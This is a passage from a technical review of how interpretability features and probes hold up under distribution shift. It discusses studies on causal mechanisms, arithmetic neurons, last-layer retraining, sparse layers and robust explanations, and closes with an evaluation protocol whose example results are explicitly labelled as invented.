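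If activations aren't sums of concept directions, sparse coding can go wrong in a different way. Suppose a model represents "guide dog" with an extra direction on top of those for "guide" and "dog". If the dictionary lacks that direction, the sparse code would have to use other concepts to account for the extra part, so it would include some that aren't there. A dense probe trained on examples of guide dogs could learn to ignore the extra direction. This might be one reason dense probes do so well on real models, though these experiments can't test it.

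The assumption can fail in image models. *BEYOND DECODABILITY* reports that models trained from scratch often have features that a linear probe can read but whose representations aren't sums of simpler parts, and that this prevents the models from generalising to new combinations without further training. The sum structure appeared only when the training data were very diverse. In a model without this structure, the failure on new combinations would come from the network itself, so a better dictionary or solver would not fix it.

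## What makes a selected set of features more likely to survive a shift?

A selected set of features is more likely to survive a shift if researchers chose it using information beyond its fit to one dataset. The available methods need different kinds of information and help support different claims.

| Remedy | Extra information it needs | Claim it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Select by causal role | A known mechanism and interventions on the network | Fidelity |
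| Reselect on balanced data | Labels for the spurious feature on a small dataset | Predictive accuracy |
| Read the features and remove some | Readable features and a person's judgement | Predictive accuracy |
| Fit to altered inputs | The network's answers to those inputs | Fidelity |
| Fit on several domains | Data from each domain | Depends on whether the target is the label or the network's output |

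### Predicting mistakes from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether features with a causal role in a model's answers are better at predicting when those answers are correct. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks:

- Indirect object identification: completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name.
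- PriceTag: deciding whether a price lies between two limits.
- RAVEL: recalling facts.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP: following an instruction.

For each task, they started from a short description of the steps that lead to the answer. In the name task, one step determines whether the answer is the first or second name. They then searched for the directions in the activations that hold this position. To test a candidate direction, they copied its value from one sentence's run into another's and checked whether the output changed as expected from the description.

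Counterfactual simulation, their first prediction method, uses these directions as follows.

1. Run the model on the new sentence and record the value that stands for the position.
2. Copy this value into the model's runs on several familiar sentences that it completes correctly.
3. Count how often the outputs change as expected. If the model answered the new sentence with the second name, each familiar run should now give its own second name.

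A high count suggests that the model computed the position properly, so its answer is probably right. Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to tell "first" from "second" on familiar sentences. If the classifier has low confidence on a new sentence, that suggests the model has made a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They then changed the inputs in ten ways, such as adding typos, rephrasing the question or replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The table averages their AUROCs over the tasks.

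| Predictor | Familiar inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe where the causal variable is | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Counterfactual simulation had an average AUROC of 0.90 on familiar inputs and did best in eight of the ten tests on changed inputs. But on lengthened UnlearnHP prompts, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.93 for the model's confidence in its answer tokens.

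The fairest test of causal selection compares the two probes, because they use the same labels and differ only in where they are applied. Their scores are almost identical on MMLU and UnlearnHP, probably because the causal variable is at the last token in those tasks. On the other three tasks, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.81 on changed inputs, compared with 0.70 for the probe at the last token. On in-distribution inputs, the two probes tied at 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.895 on RAVEL, so testing on those inputs alone could not have shown which probe would transfer better.

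### Why it matters whether the network uses a feature

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. A feature the model doesn't use can predict that behaviour only through a correlation, which a shift can break without changing the model.

A model's use of a feature isn't enough to make that feature likely to survive a shift, though. Huang and colleagues found representations in earlier layers that strongly affected the output but predicted mistakes poorly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

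A network can also use a spurious feature. The mushroom network used white spots, so causal selection would have picked them. That would have helped an auditor predict the network's decisions in the wet forest, but it would not have helped a person avoid poisonous mushrooms there.

Counterfactual simulation also requires a known mechanism. On MMLU, whose questions share little except their format, it scored 0.785 on familiar inputs, less than the 0.810 scored by the model's confidence. If the model reaches a correct answer on new inputs through a different mechanism, the method will treat the absence of the known one as a sign of error. How often this happens depends on whether models reuse their mechanisms when the inputs change.

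### Do the same neurons do arithmetic in symbols, text and code?

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving three Llama-3 models the same simple calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the format. The largest, Llama-3-8B, got 97% of 2,520 multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

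For each format, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by how much the correct answer depended on them. They estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, then measured it exactly for the top 2,000 in each layer by replacing the neuron's activation with one from a different problem. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlapped less as the researchers included more neurons.

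They then tested the shared neurons by replacing activations with average values. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction once the lists held roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

In one experiment, Naganna and colleagues used calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate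 circuits.

That conclusion goes a little too far. A linear probe could often read the answer from the activations by layer 19, and the copied neurons come from layer 16 onwards, so the copied activations probably already contained the answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons can output an answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence that the model calculated the answer in the same way. Naganna and colleagues also cite earlier work by Mamidanna and others, who found a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the last token in direct arithmetic but fails on word problems and code. The later part of the mechanism therefore seems to carry over to new formats better than the earlier part.

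The neurons' roles varied more across formats than the list of neurons did. Following earlier research, Naganna and colleagues sorted neurons into families, such as those that respond when a result lies in a certain range. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, though the families overlapped considerably (a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 between pairs of formats). A researcher could reasonably expect such a list to carry over to a new format, but should recheck each neuron's description.

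The conditions here favour transfer because the calculation is identical in every format, the answer is always a single token, and the researchers selected the neurons on problems that the model solved correctly. Legal and trivia questions have much less in common than these formats do.

### Reselecting on balanced data

If researchers know which feature is spurious, they can collect a small dataset in which it no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with image and text classifiers. They trained each network normally, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one by logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They fitted it on data with equal numbers of examples from each group, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. They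 repeated the fit on ten random balanced samples and averaged the weights.

The usual score for this problem is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. In the waterbird photographs, the rarest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier can do badly on that group and still have a high average accuracy.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
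|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results were close to those of Group DRO, the strongest method at the time, which retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data.

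The method works because the networks had learned the relevant features but gave them too little weight. One network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. The same network reached 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

Reweighting can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit above a car or a truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle during training. A new last layer built on this network identified vehicles about as accurately as a layer built on a network that had seen only digits, whose accuracy was 61.4%. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy.

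Later work mostly supported last-layer retraining. In an updated version of their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues report Izmailov and others' finding that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from specialised methods. Qiu and others removed the need for balanced data by giving more weight to held-out examples that the network predicted badly. In a 2023 comparison by Yang and others, last-layer retraining had the best average performance on benchmarks where the spurious feature was unknown. However, Lee and others found that the right layers to retrain depend on the shift, and the last layer isn't always the right one.

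The same step can help someone with a sparse probe. Balanced data supply examples in which two otherwise matching features differ, so the lasso's selection between them is no longer arbitrary. But averaging the weights from the ten fits can keep every feature that any fit selected, so the final list may be long. The new layer also changes the classifier. Its weights show which features could support a better prediction, so an auditor can't use them to explain which features the original network relied on.

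### Reading the features and removing the wrong ones

Sometimes nobody knows in advance what the spurious feature is. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reduces the number of features the last layer uses so that people can look through them for it. The method refits the layer with an elastic net and keeps the sparsest version whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. For a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, this left about 20 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell more for photographs of ten kinds of place, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

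Reading only the largest weights of the original dense layer works less well than using the sparse layer. A toxic-comment classifier limited to its five most heavily weighted features was 82% accurate with the sparse layer and 55% accurate, close to chance, with the dense one. People also understood the sparse layer better. Annotators saw five of the features for an unnamed class and picked which of three photographs the network would match to it. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

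Wong and colleagues used this method to examine a toxicity classifier that other researchers had trained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as toxic. Many of the features that now served as evidence against toxicity responded to such words. When Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version had correctly labelled toxic, it labelled 74.4% of them harmless. The original dense version labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments harmless, which suggests that the problem wasn't just an artefact of the sparse layer.

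A control with unrelated words would make this evidence more convincing. The paper's three examples had toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52 before the change, barely above the cut-off of 0.5, so an unrelated word might also have moved them below it.

Once people have found a spurious feature, they can remove it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method for this called SHIFT. It finds the SAE latents that affect a classifier's output, and a person then switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether someone is a doctor or a nurse partly from their gender. The person using SHIFT switches off the latents that respond to feminine pronouns. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT improves the classifier's generalisation.

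SHIFT doesn't require balanced data, so it is attractive when almost every nurse in the data is a woman. But it depends on accurate descriptions of the latents, and a person would have had no reason to remove the "living room" latent that failed in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues pruned irrelevant latents from their probes, the gains on shifted data were small at best, though their procedure was simpler than SHIFT because it used descriptions without tracing causal effects. The remaining latents may carry the same information as the removed ones, so a researcher should check afterwards whether a new probe can still recover gender.

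### Fitting an explanation to altered inputs

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, changed the procedure for fitting explanations. Their explanations use a model's inputs rather than its internal features, but the problem is the same. If two input variables always have the same value in the data, an explanation that uses the first has perfect fidelity to a model that uses the second, until the two values differ.

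Their method, ROPE, chooses the explanation *E* of a model *B* that minimises

average over *x* of max over δ of loss(*E*(*x* + δ), *B*(*x* + δ)).

Here δ is a change to the inputs, with limits on its total size and on the change to any single input. For each example, the fit uses the change that makes the explanation and the model disagree most. With the two identical inputs, changing only the second alters the model's output but not the explanation's, so the fit rules out the explanation based on the first.

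The lasso also protects against a worst-case disturbance of the features, but that protection applies when the labels stay the same. ROPE gets a new output from the model for each altered input, which provides evidence about what the model uses.

Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted explanations to a neural network using data from one place, then tested their fidelity on data from another. They compared ROPE with LIME and SHAP, which combine linear explanations of individual predictions, and with MUSE, which produces rules. The table gives the share of cases in which each explanation matched the network, first in the original place and then in the new one.

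| Explanation | Bail, two states | Graduation, two school districts | Diabetes, two counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

The version with several sets of rules had the highest fidelity everywhere. The single linear model lost the least fidelity when the place changed, but mainly because its fidelity was already low. On the bail data, it still matched the network less often in the new state than LIME did, so a small drop in fidelity is not enough to recommend an explanation. The main comparison doesn't include the same sets of rules fitted without the worst-case step, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from that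 step.

Researchers could apply the same idea to neurons by altering activations and running the rest of the network. But some altered activations may be combinations that no real input produces, and an explanation that uses its few features to account for those may describe realistic inputs less well.

### Fitting on several domains at once

Data from a second domain can distinguish between features that data from the first could not. In the mushroom example, red caps matched one more label than white spots in the home forest, but across the home and sunny forests together, white spots matched 199 labels and red caps matched 198.

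With the wet forest as the second domain, red caps predict 200 labels correctly and spots predict 159. Choosing red caps is therefore right for predicting poison but wrong for describing the network. If the researcher fits to the network's outputs instead, spots match the output for every mushroom in all the forests. With the lookalike forest as the second domain, no rule based on the two features gets more than half of the 200 labels right, so the researcher can tell that the link between features and labels has changed.

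A researcher can select features in each domain separately and keep those that recur, as Naganna and colleagues did with their three formats. Pooling the data instead would let a large domain outweigh a small one. Another option is to leave out one domain at a time and look for weights that shrink or change sign, which is how Fomin found shortcuts among SAE latents. None of these methods helps if every domain contains the same spurious correlation, as when ten hospitals all put a metal marker on the X-rays of their sickest patients.

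### A protocol for one new domain

Suppose a company's network flags toxic comments. A researcher used comments from a news site to fit a probe that predicts the flags from eight of the network's neurons. The researcher now has 2,000 comments from a gaming forum, which people have labelled as toxic or harmless.

1. Freeze the original probe, including its cut-off and the scaling of its features. Split the forum comments into one half for refitting and one for testing.
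2. Compare the joint activations of the eight neurons on the two sites, as a partial check of the overlap condition.
3. For predictive accuracy, score the frozen probe against the human labels. Report both AUROC and balanced accuracy at the old cut-off. Include a dense probe from the news site as a comparison.
4. For fidelity, compare the frozen probe with the network's flags, and report agreement separately for comments that the network misjudged. Then suppress the eight neurons on forum comments and compare the effect with that of eight random neurons from the same layers.
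5. Refit the weights of the same eight neurons on the first half of the forum data, then let the method choose eight neurons afresh. Do the same with eight random neurons.
6. For stable selection, compare the new list with the old one. Repeat the selection on fresh samples from the news site, of the same size as the forum sample, to see how much the list changes without any shift. Count near-copies that replace each other separately.

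Here are some invented results.

| Test | News site | Gaming forum |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, AUROC for human labels | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Frozen probe, agreement with the network | 93% | 80% |
| The same, where the network was wrong | 88% | 55% |
| Same neurons, new weights, agreement with the network | 93% | 91% |
| Eight new neurons, agreement with the network | 93% | 92% |
| Eight random neurons, agreement with the network | 71% | 70% |
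| Similarity to the original list | 0.60 | 0.45 |

After the shift, the probe still ranks toxic comments above harmless ones almost as well as before, but it no longer reliably describes the network, especially its mistakes. New weights restore most of the agreement between the probe and the network, so the same neurons still work after the shift but need different weights. If new neurons had helped and new weights hadn't, the selection would have failed.

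The similarity of 0.45 means that the two lists of eight neurons share five. Lists that share six have a similarity of 0.60, so moving to the forum changed only about one more neuron than a new sample from the news site would have.

The researcher should report all of these figures with their uncertainty, since the network may have misjudged only 150 of the 1,000 test comments. If the researcher then uses the test half to choose between the old list and a new one, getting an unbiased score for the chosen list requires fresh comments. Fresh comments from the same forum would show how well the list works there, but testing whether it survives another shift would require comments from a third site.
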